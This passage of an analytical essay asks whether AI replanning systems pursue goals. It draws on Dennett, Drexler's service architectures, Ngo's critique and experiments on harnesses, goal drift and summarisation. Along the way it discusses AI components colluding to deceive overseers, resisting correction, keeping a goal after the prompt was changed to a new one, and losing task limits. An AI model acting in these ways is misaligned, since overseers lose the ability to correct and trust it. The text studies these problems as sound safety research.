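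A system that chooses wrongly every time also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because always missing a target is no more likely to happen by accident than always hitting it. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

By this measure, the thermostat scores 1 bit per decision, the maximum for a two-way choice, if it switches the furnace on whenever the room is too cold and off whenever it is too warm. It still scores 1 bit after the electrician reverses the heater, even though every decision is then wrong and it completely fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

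The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. MacDermott and colleagues' score describes behavior under the conditions the system has been running in, while Kenton and colleagues ask about changed conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes could help distinguish true goals from spurious ones that happened to fit. Their score allows for degrees in another way, since a replanner that always picks the best of eight plans earns 3 bits per decision, more than any two-way switch can. But scores add up across decisions, so comparisons need care. A thermostat that makes 100 correct decisions accumulates 100 bits, far more than a replanner that makes one excellent decision.

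MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. The scores fell toward zero as they made the agents' moves more random. They then made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high when the algorithm could search for the goal that best explained the behavior. The agents were heading for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal explained this better than the official one.

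A similar search on a company's orchestrator might reveal a goal that nobody wrote down. But the evaluator would have to run many different policies in the system's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be impractical for large problems. The evaluator would also have to choose the supposed goal carefully, because any system whose choices follow a fixed rule gets the maximum score if that goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs.

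### The intentional stance

The idea behind this score comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses its material makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

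Dennett himself raises the objection that the lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He replies that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

Dennett is willing to attribute about half a dozen beliefs to a thermostat, but these are hardly about temperature, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines adding an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. He sees no sharp line in this sequence, but each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without changing its internal organization, and more reasonable to say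 that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

An LLM orchestrator seems to break this pattern, because a company can move it from support tickets to unpaid invoices by editing a few sentences. It does fit Dennett's other expectation, that a richer system responds to a changed environment by changing its internal state. An orchestrator moved to invoices would produce plans about customers, due dates and payments, while a thermostat moved to a water tank goes through the same few states as before.

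*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests when it is useful to explain behavior by goals. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and only these. What they share is the goal of getting food. By this standard, there is little reason to attribute a goal to a thermostat, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The case is stronger for a replanner, because merging duplicate tickets, writing to customers and reporting a bug have little in common as operations. An observer who ignored the target of 200 would struggle to explain why the same system did all three.

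### Whether the measure depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures only how well a chosen model fits a system, and a different model could give a different score.

Their most persuasive argument is that the same behavior can fit several goals, depending on how finely an observer describes them. A tennis player may play the same strokes whether she wants to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. The support pipeline might be aiming for 200 open tickets, 200 tickets as this particular database counts them, or 200 tickets until the end of the year, and a log from an ordinary month fits all three equally well. Interaction adds another problem, because when two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's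 best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, since raw weights are a crude place to look for a goal and the networks were far simpler than an LLM. An orchestrator is also easier to inspect in one respect, because its target is often written in a prompt or settings file.

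In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues take agency to require a boundary, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behavior that adapts in light of the goal. They argue that an observer has to make a separate choice to settle each of these. For example, the observer has to choose which goals count, because even a broken thermostat that always gives a setting of 20°C fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C. Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

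Dennett's answer seems to me the best one available, though the choice of words matters: 

an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or leave it alone, but whether its predictions then succeed is a matter of fact. The same holds for the score. Two evaluators may disagree about whether to treat the ticket count or the speed of replies as the target. Once they agree on the target, the options and the conditions, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits for both of them.

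Dennett develops the point in *Real Patterns* (1991) with pictures made of 900 dots, in which black and white bars alternate under varying amounts of random noise. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the picture is shorter than a list of every dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it." A year of the support pipeline's actions would fill a long log, and the rule "close the expected arrivals plus half the excess over 200" makes the description much shorter. A goal doesn't shorten the description of the broken thermostat, because "it always gives 20" is already as short as a description can be. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, based on the length of the shortest program that could interpret the system as an instance of the pattern. That would count against goals that fit only through an elaborate translation.

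This reply preserves the claim that some goal descriptions are objectively better than others. It does not show that there is always a single best one, and Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations may do about equally well. Experiments can often decide between them. For example, an evaluator could give the pipeline a second database with a different count, or move its clock past the end of the year, and see which description still predicts what it does. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent is fully observable, pursues the goal optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. LLM agents are unlikely to meet those conditions, so an evaluator can rule out some goals but can't be sure which of the remaining ones the agent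 will pursue in a new environment.

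## The view that a well-structured replanning system remains a service

On the view that builds on Drexler, whether a replanning system is still a service depends on who set its target, who chooses its plans and when its work ends. An engineer can usually find these things out even when the system's behavior leaves its goal uncertain. The system can check its results and replan a hundred times a day and still be a service, as long as its tasks have limits and someone outside the planning machinery controls the goal.

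### Rational parts without a shared utility function

Much of the concern about advanced AI starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. In his 2019 report, Drexler grants that a single service can fit this description, but points out that the conditions are easy to meet. A program that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because neither can make inconsistent choices.

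He also denies that the description carries over from the services to the system they form. There is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities, and rational agents who interact can end up with one outcome when all of them would prefer another. For example, suppose three evaluation services choose among plans A, B and C for the ticket backlog by majority vote. Their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

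A collection of rational services therefore need not act like one large maximizer. But a system can pursue a goal persistently without maximizing anything. If all three plans close tickets, the evaluators could cycle through them, adopting a different one every week, while the count kept returning to 200. The argument about utility does not address the feedback loop, so Drexler's case depends more on what he says about the goals themselves.

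### Tasks with limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give an AI system reason to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help achieve almost any goal. Drexler recalls an example from a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. A machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery.

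Drexler replies that this reasoning applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Minsky's machine is dangerous because "best possible" has no limit. A program that has ten minutes and one computer to choose a move gains nothing from acquiring a second computer next week. If designers also penalize resource use, stronger optimization makes the system use fewer resources.

He holds the same position in a recent summary of his work, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would favor gathering resources and preserving itself, but he disputes that high capability brings such goals with it. In his view, they depend on how people design systems and set tasks.

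By this standard, the original support pipeline has a flaw. Each of its services performs a bounded task, but the goal "keep the backlog at 200" has no deadline, budget or final step.

### Plans that include their own revision

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler proposed an alternative to the single agent that forms a goal, plans in private and acts. Several generative models receive the goal in their prompts and propose different plans. Separate critics compare the plans, and most are discarded. Task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, and independent monitors report results that are used to revise it. Drexler thinks this suits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, while a single agent may be fine for driving a car or playing a board game.

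Replanning is an ordinary part of this design. *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, which followed a month later, lists updating plans in response to interim results as one of the roles. It also specifies that "choice is a human function", while AI systems evaluate and explain the options. People therefore hold the reference, and the planning models receive a copy of it each time they work.

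He deals with corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction, in the same way. An agent with a goal of its own may defend that goal against change, but a planning model that receives its goal as text will plan for a different goal when the text changes. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that the problem does not arise "when plans include plans for revising plans". If a factory plan calls for a review after the foundations are finished, a system that follows the plan has no reason to avoid stopping for the review. The argument is weaker for a correction that the plan does not provide for. Someone who wants to stop the work a month before the review needs a way to do so that does not depend on the plan.

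### The support pipeline redrawn

A pipeline on these principles might give the company's support manager a decision every Monday:

| Role | Who or what fills it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The manager | The goal lapses on Friday unless she renews it |
| Proposing plans | Three planning models | One hour, and no power to act |
| Criticizing plans | Two other models with no memory of earlier weeks | One hour, and no power to act |
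| Choosing a plan | The manager, who reads the critics' reports | One choice for the week |
| Carrying out the plan | The answering services | 550 closed tickets in five days |
| Monitoring | A service that counts open tickets and another that checks a sample of the closed ones | They can pause the work but cannot extend it |

Suppose the week starts with 200 open tickets and a forecast of 100 arrivals a day. The allowance of 550 covers the 500 expected arrivals and leaves 50 to spare. The chosen plan uses the old rule with k = 0.5, so each day the services close 100 tickets plus half the excess over 200.

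If the manager reopens 100 tickets on Monday morning, the excess falls to 50 that evening, then to 25, about 13 and about 6 over the next three evenings. By Thursday evening the services have closed about 494 tickets. On Friday another 100 arrive, but the services can close only 56 before they reach their limit, so work stops and the week ends with 250 open tickets. The original pipeline would have closed about 597 tickets, ended the week with about 203 open, and continued the following week.

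The redrawn pipeline controls the backlog less well because of the limit. A good monitor could reduce this disadvantage by forecasting the shortfall on Monday, giving the manager four days to raise the allowance or accept a higher backlog.

In this design, the daily count guides adjustments to the work within the week, and the weekly results go to the planning models and the manager. A bad weekly result can lead to a change in the target as well as the method. If everyone forgets about the pipelines, the original keeps working toward 200 tickets indefinitely, while the redrawn one stops on Friday.

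### Drexler's concession about coupled services

Dividing the work does not guarantee this kind of restraint, and Drexler does not claim that it does. He warns in Section 14.8 of his report that coupled services could develop unintended and potentially risky agent-like behavior. One reason he gives is that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", or between rational maximizing and the reactive behavior that blind evolution produces. Elsewhere he accepts that people could combine services to do everything a unitary agent can. He also notes that evolution has made powerful agents out of simpler cognitive systems.

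He therefore asks for two kinds of research. Design studies would show how to make collections of services stable, reliable and transparent, while agent-oriented studies would look for features that could make a system start behaving like an agent. He expects particular difficulty with highly adaptive systems that people deliberately give an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds deceptive AI systems and human misuse to the remaining risks, but treats them as problems of engineering and governance, not as inevitable results of capability.

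The concession brings him close to those who think goal-directedness comes in degrees. It also limits how much calling a system a service can assure us about its behavior, because inspecting open-loop parts one at a time can miss a closed loop that they form together. The whole system needs testing, and retesting whenever someone adds a connection.

### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the report with Drexler several times, responded to it in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services, Drexler's name for a collection of services that can together perform any task. Ngo's main objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker services are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

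His doubts about combining weak services came partly from writing the essay. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He has no objection to modular AI systems, but he expects those that learn their own internal divisions to outperform those whose divisions people can understand. He adds that if any part that does useful computation can be a service, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and their combination is as unsafe as any other agent.

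Ngo's best example of a service that is hard to make safe is an overseer that combines other services to perform new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world and great skill at planning. It would probably also have to run for arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. An orchestrator that replans has a very similar job.

Drexler answered a similar dilemma in an online discussion by saying that his argument does not require the components to have limited intelligence. He had already stressed that an open agency divides work by role, and that very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The safety is supposed to come from the structure, as the title of *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* suggests. His report had listed conditions that make it hard for AI systems to collude in deceiving people, including large numbers of systems, different histories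 and objectives, and no memory from one decision to the next. It also helps if a single critic can expose the deception.

He would answer that the overseer's job can be divided too. *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* observes that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task. A model could write a five-year plan in a minute and stop, leaving other services to carry out the steps and check them. Ngo anticipated this reply and said the real disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer could compete.

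LLMs have weakened Ngo's argument since 2019. Ngo was thinking of narrow services that each lacked the others' knowledge. Today one general model can fill every role in an orchestrator under different prompts, and each copy has the same broad knowledge. Combining services is still difficult, as the SAP orchestrator's poor results with 200 of them suggest, but the essay would now be a much less convincing example of this.

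The same change makes the other half of the dilemma worse. Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier, and a planner and a critic that run on the same model are about as similar as two components can be. They may also share blind spots, so the critic could approve a bad plan without any collusion. Drexler's later work suggests that different prompts are enough for roles that are distinct but alike, with further training for the rest. This may produce varied plans, but it is a weak safeguard against faults in the shared model. Using critics from different developers would help, but it would make the system more complicated.

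Ngo also expects competition to remove people from decision-making. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and it may merge its services into one system with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to *Comments on CAIS*, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models. But he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority and choose among the options that AI systems offer.

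### Organizations that resist a change of goal

Drexler takes human institutions as his model. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how, in these institutions, some people propose plans, others choose among them, and others carry out limited assignments. Such institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands everything and no unified agent is in control.

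A reader of *The Open Agency Model* drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, the reader wrote, but their goals can be notoriously hard to change, and a corporation made up of good people can still do harm. The reader also objected that designers can give a unitary agent a deadline and a budget too. Another comment warned of immense pressure inside an open agency to obtain a larger budget.

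In his later work, Drexler comes closest to an answer when he contrasts AI components with employees. He writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that AI systems can be more stable, transparent and steerable in every role than humans, who have "personal agendas and ambitions". A department head may fight a reorganization in which she would lose her job, but a planning model that receives a new prompt every week has no career to protect, and its task doesn't reward it for surviving until the next prompt.

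This answers part of the objection. Ant colonies keep to their goals without ambitious ants, and much of the inertia in human organizations comes from forms, contracts and procedures that outlast the decisions behind them. AI systems can have the same inertia. Suppose the support manager raises the target to 300 tickets so that the services can spend longer on each reply. The planning models get the new number, but the monitor's alarm still uses the 200 that someone entered a year ago. The alarm goes off every day, and the replanner treats it as a failure and schedules more closures. The system now works against the manager's decision, although none of its parts has any interest in keeping the old target.

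Software can still be easier to correct than a government department, because an engineer who finds the old number can replace it in a minute. But the example shows that one system can hold several copies of a goal, so putting the goal in a prompt makes it easy to change only if the other copies are changed too.

The point about budgets for unitary agents is harder to answer. If a deadline and a spending limit are what prevent open-ended pursuit, they should largely prevent it in a single agent too. Division into roles adds a separate constraint, because the component that proposes a plan has no power to approve it.

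### What automatic replanning removes

In Drexler's view, a replanning system remains a service if people supply the goal, someone other than the planner chooses the plan, the components share little memory, and the work ends. Automatic replanning affects each of these conditions differently. It need not change the goal; the SAP orchestrator and the system that wrote a research paper both kept theirs.

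The separate step of choosing a plan is easier to lose, as happened when the research-paper system approved its own repair. A company could restore some independent judgment by having a different AI model choose, but that would not meet the requirement in *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* that people make the choice.

Replanning also requires some memory, since a planner with no information about the last failure is likely to repeat it. Drexler accepts persistent memory in a focused task, but he wants it to consist of descriptions that people can interpret and audit. A record of which steps failed would probably qualify, but notes that the models write for one another and no person reads would not.

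The condition that the work must end is the most vulnerable. Each new plan can have its own deadline and budget, but if the system can renew them whenever they run out, the series of plans has no limit. A useful cap has to cover the whole series, as the AnovaX voice assistant's six-turn limit does. The SAP orchestrator's limit on calls only pauses the work.

The company could undo the redrawn support pipeline by adding a single service that checks the number of open tickets every Friday and renews the goal and the allowance if there are more than 200. By itself, this service would be bounded, because it reads one number, returns yes or no, and stops.

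## The view that goal pursuit comes from the model inside the loop

A two-line script could serve as the renewal service and keep the pipeline running past Friday. People who think the goal pursuit comes from the model accept this, but they argue that the script only gives the system more time. They think how the system uses that time depends on the AI model that makes the plans, and on whether its developers trained it to keep working until a task is finished.

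Ngo made an early version of this argument about his overseer. In *Comments on CAIS*, he accepts that developers can train many services in ways that leave them naturally bounded and short-sighted. He doubts that this works for an overseer, which would probably need very long training episodes. In reinforcement learning, an episode is the stretch of activity over which the rewards add up. If the reward at step t is r(t) and the episode has T steps, training favors whatever raises the total:

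r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

Suppose a planning model for the support backlog receives a daily reward that is higher when the backlog is lower. If an episode lasts one day, spending Monday tracing a software fault only reduces the model's reward, because the benefit arrives after the episode has ended. In a month-long episode, the same work increases the reward on many later days, and so does carrying on after a failed attempt. Training over long episodes therefore rewards persistence directly.

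Ngo worries that an overseer trained like this may be goal-oriented and could then use the other services to pursue its own goals. He assumes that some combination of services performs well on most complex tasks. Drexler could hardly reject that assumption, since a collection of services would be of little use if it were false. But Ngo offers no evidence that long episodes would give an overseer goals that differ from the ones people assign.

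### Which part is the controller?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* attributes goal pursuit to the harness, the software surrounding the model. The model receives only the part of the system's state that the harness includes in the prompt. After it answers, it remembers nothing except what the harness puts in the next prompt, and it can correct a mistake only if the harness reports the result. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but on this account the response to a mistake comes from the harness and does not improve with the model.

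This is right about memory and feedback, but it overstates the harness's part in the response. When a harness passes on an error message, the model still has to write a different plan, so Wang and colleagues have good reason to call the model the regulator. A thermostat likewise depends on the wire to its sensor for readings, but the thermostat is still the controller. A harness usually does more than a wire, though, because it may also set the rules for retrying and stopping.

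*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) instead examines which functions lie on each side of the boundary between model and software. The title alludes to Descartes' division between mind and body. The model is a predictive core that learned mostly from records of human activity. The software, called the runtime, operates tools, stores memory, enforces permissions and determines when to stop. Any information the model needs about these functions must cross the boundary as text or structured data. In brains, by contrast, prediction evolved to serve control, and the two are densely connected.

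The paper describes three kinds of design:

- **Bounded services** leave goals, permissions and action to people and tightly limited software.
- **Cartesian agents** combine a learned core with an engineered runtime, as most current LLM agents do.
- **Integrated agents** learn to manage memory, recovery and stopping inside the model.

The SAP orchestrator is a Cartesian agent. Its runtime enforces the limit on calls to services, so the planning model cannot override it. LLMs evaluate the replies and decide whether the plan needs to change. Keeping functions in the runtime lets developers log and restrict behavior there, but it also makes the system sensitive to small details, such as the format of a tool description.

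Training can move a function from the surrounding software into the model without changing how the system's components are connected. When developers train a model on the outcomes of long tasks with tools, it can learn its own ways of choosing tools, recovering from errors and deciding when to stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless someone deliberately resists it, leaving fewer controls outside the model. Something like Ngo's overseer could then develop gradually inside an existing product.

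### What replacing a part would show

An engineer could test where the support pipeline's goal pursuit comes from by replacing its planning model and leaving everything else unchanged. If the count keeps returning to 200, the goal pursuit comes from the loop. The engineer could also remove the orchestrator and give the bare model last week's notes. If the model goes back to reducing the backlog without further instructions, the goal pursuit comes from the model.

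Neither result would be quite that clear. Two LLMs from different companies may both have learned to finish tasks, so swapping one for the other could leave that habit in place. A better replacement is the original fixed formula, which keeps the backlog near 200 without having learned anything, so the loop is enough for this goal. However, the formula could never trace the extra tickets to a faulty update, and most of the work that companies give to orchestrators is more like that kind of diagnosis. The bare model would have read the target in its notes, so it would supply only the readiness to pursue a target.

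### The same model in different software

Several experiments have varied the model and the harness separately, but they measured task success, which depends on skill as well as persistence. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports an experiment on coding tasks, and *DeltaScience* (2026) reports one on scientific problems. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, covered a much wider range of tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also reran the same model in the same harness to measure how much the results varied by chance, a control that most comparisons lack.

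| Study | Design | Effect of changing the harness | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 3 models, 3 harnesses, 100 coding tasks, 2 runs | 8.5 to 13 points | 2.5 to 5 points |
| *DeltaScience* | One harness swap and two model swaps, scored from 0 to 100 | 11 points | 5.1 and 6 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 models, 2 harnesses each, 6,627 tasks, 3 trials | Range of 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Range of 0.451 |
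| Liu and Han | 7 models, 3 harnesses, 45 hard coding tasks | 13% of outcomes changed, the same as in a rerun | 26% of outcomes changed |

The results conflict largely because the researchers varied the models and harnesses by different amounts, and whichever component varies more looks more important. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* used three models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, but its harnesses ranged from no retries to self-checks and rollback. Shi and colleagues used models ranging from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6.

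No harness in these comparisons removed feedback altogether. The simplest one in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* is labeled "open-loop", but it kept a record of every earlier step and passed on raw error messages. The three models solved between 52% and 55% of the tasks with it. The experiment therefore shows how much retries and checks add to a simple loop, but not what a model does without a loop.

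Liu and Han provide good evidence that a simple loop can be enough. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives a model only a command line and does not manage the growing record. The commercial product Claude Code adds specialized tools, long instructions and automatic summaries. Averaged over four models on up to 445 coding tasks, the two harnesses' success rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The same model also tended to edit the same files in either harness, which suggests that much of the strategy came from the model.

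Step limits may explain part of the disagreement, because an elaborate harness may matter more when the model has few steps to correct its own mistakes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* allowed 50 steps per task, and models in the simplest harness often ran out. In Liu and Han's experiment, one model took 141 steps on hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent.

A harness can also accidentally end the model's pursuit of a goal. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger task set. When replies hit a length limit, which happened in 52 of Claude Code's attempts, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, so the limit ended 34 of its attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit helped, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent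 on the 45 hard tasks.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, gives mixed evidence on whether better models will depend less on the harness. On one measure of success, stronger models varied less from harness to harness, with a correlation of −0.73 between strength and variation, but the correlation was +0.16 when only full credit counted.

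Training a model for one harness can increase its dependence on that harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the same models without that training varied far less. This fits the idea that the model learns patterns specific to its training harness, which may not suit another.

Shi and colleagues came closest to observing persistence directly, by reading records of failed attempts. GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up on difficult tasks, and it did so more often in a harness that moved it through planning, execution and completion in order than in one that allowed repeated correction. Claude models usually took about the same number of turns however hard the task was. How long a system keeps trying therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

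### Goal drift

A more direct way to find out what holds a goal is to pressure a system to abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with a simulated investment fund. They instructed an LLM in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the record) either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, then used news stories and emails to push it toward the other goal. They tested four models of the time, with 20 random variations of each scenario. When the prompt stated a profit goal only briefly, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift). Stronger wording reduced the drift considerably.

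Arike and colleagues also had the models pursue a temporary goal for up to 64 steps before returning to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on target after 64. To find the cause, they replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the model's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of replies. They cautiously concluded that the models were copying patterns in their own records and that distance from the instructions mattered less.

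Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They calculate drift at each step from the money invested in stocks that fit the goal (A) and in stocks that do not (B):

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / total budget

If a fund with a budget of $100 million invests $80 million in suitable stocks and $20 million in the others, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Over 30 steps and ten runs per model, drift stayed close to zero for every model except the older GPT-4o mini.

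Menon and colleagues then swapped the model partway through. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from its goal. A newer model took over for another ten steps with the same instructions, tools and record. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift on their own, generally continued in the direction GPT-4o mini had taken. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

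This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that long-run coherence comes from the harness. The goal was in the system prompt throughout and the software did not change, yet whether the fund returned to its goal depended on the model. The result is also evidence against attributing coherence entirely to the model, because the same model could keep a goal when given a clean record but lose it when given a bad one. The effect also varied with the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the model only had to sort a queue of patients, nearly all the models recovered after taking over.

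Menon and colleagues also edited the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as their own records showed them doing, although the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. Training seems to have made the models that switched generally ready to pursue whatever goal the prompt contains, which is a weaker kind of goal-orientation than Ngo feared. But these experiments tested only goals that people wrote into prompts, so they don't show whether long training also gives models goals of their own.

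### Resuming from a summary

Long tasks regularly put models in nearly the same position as the bare model with its notes. When the record grows too long, the harness has the model write a summary, deletes the record and starts again from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the harness fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they had to summarize early and often or only once or twice per run. They resumed the work successfully because the goal stayed fixed and their progress was saved in files they could reread.

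The summaries preserved the rules of the task less well. In one benchmark, the model had to recreate an existing program and was not allowed to copy it, use the internet or build on the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. That experiment covered only two programs, but Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conversations between programmers and AI agents. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

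A system that works from summaries can therefore keep its goal but lose the limits on how to pursue it. In the redrawn support pipeline, if the weekly limit of 550 tickets appeared only in the planning model's instructions, a summary could omit it while the target of 200 remained in a settings file. This is a reason to put the limit in the software that closes the tickets.

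## How short plans, remade every cycle, add up to lasting pursuit

A system can pursue a goal for years without ever planning more than an hour ahead. Engineers build such controllers using model predictive control (MPC), which is common in chemical plants and oil refineries. Of the methods in control engineering, MPC is the most similar to an AI system that replans, and its mathematics shows when a series of short plans adds up to lasting pursuit and when it achieves nothing.

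### One cycle of model predictive control

An MPC controller repeats five steps:

1. Measure the current state of the system.
2. Use a mathematical model to predict the results of different series of actions over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon.
3. Choose the series with the lowest total cost.
4. Carry out only the first action.
5. Measure again, and plan the same distance ahead from the new state.

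Engineers call this a receding horizon because the end of the plan moves forward one step each time the system acts. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, describes the later actions in each plan as predictions that the system isn't committed to carrying out. The controller needs them to evaluate the first action. A robot that has to brake, for example, needs a horizon at least as long as its stopping time, or it may choose a speed that scores well now but leaves it unable to stop later.

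Ideally, a controller would minimize its costs over an unlimited future, but that calculation is usually intractable. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), repeated short plans often perform almost as well if engineers choose the planning horizon and the costs carefully.

### Planning one, two or unlimited cycles ahead

The support pipeline shows how close the approximation can be. Let x(t) be the excess over 200 tickets in cycle t, and let u(t) be the change that the services make to it, beyond handling the expected arrivals. Closing extra tickets makes u negative. Then:

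x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

Suppose each cycle costs x² + u², so that both a large excess and a large burst of extra work are expensive. The planner also counts the square of the excess at the end of the plan, at the same weight. With a horizon of one cycle, it chooses u to minimize:

x² + u² + (x + u)²

The planner cannot change the first term. The sum of the other two is smallest when u = −x/2, so the planner removes half the excess, which is the old backlog rule with k = 0.5.

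A two-cycle planner works out its second action first, which is to remove half of whatever excess remains. If that excess is y, the penalty from then on is y² + (y/2)² + (y/2)², or 1.5y². If the current excess is x and the first action changes it by u, the planner chooses u to minimize u² + 1.5(x + u)². This gives u = −0.6x, which leaves 40% of the excess.

The same method works for any horizon. If w is the weight on the excess that remains after the first action, that action leaves a fraction 1/(1 + w) of the original excess. Each cycle added to the horizon replaces w with 1 + w/(1 + w), and the weight soon converges to the golden ratio, about 1.618.

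| Horizon | Weight w | Excess left after each cycle | Path of an 80-ticket excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 1 | 50% | 40, 20, 10 |
| 2 cycles | 1.5 | 40% | 32, 13, 5 |
| 3 cycles | 1.6 | 38.5% | 31, 12, 5 |
| Unlimited | 1.618 | 38.2% | 31, 12, 4 |

Planning two cycles ahead instead of one makes a noticeable difference, but everything beyond that adds less than two percentage points.

The two-cycle planner's forecasts are also wrong. Starting from an excess of 80 tickets, it plans to reach 32 and then 16. In the second cycle, it makes a new two-cycle plan and removes 60% again, so the excess falls to 13 instead of 16. The backlog therefore follows a path that was in none of the plans. After five cycles the excess is below one ticket, although no plan covered more than two cycles. If the manager reopens 100 tickets a year later, the planner will remove those as well.

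Drexler pointed out that writing a long-term plan can be a short task. Conversely, a system can pursue one target indefinitely through a series of very short plans, so the length of its plans is a poor guide to how long it will keep going. The system persists because its cost formula contains the reference and a loop reapplies the formula every cycle. This is good evidence that a whole system can be persistent even if its planner is not.

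### What the end of the plan is worth

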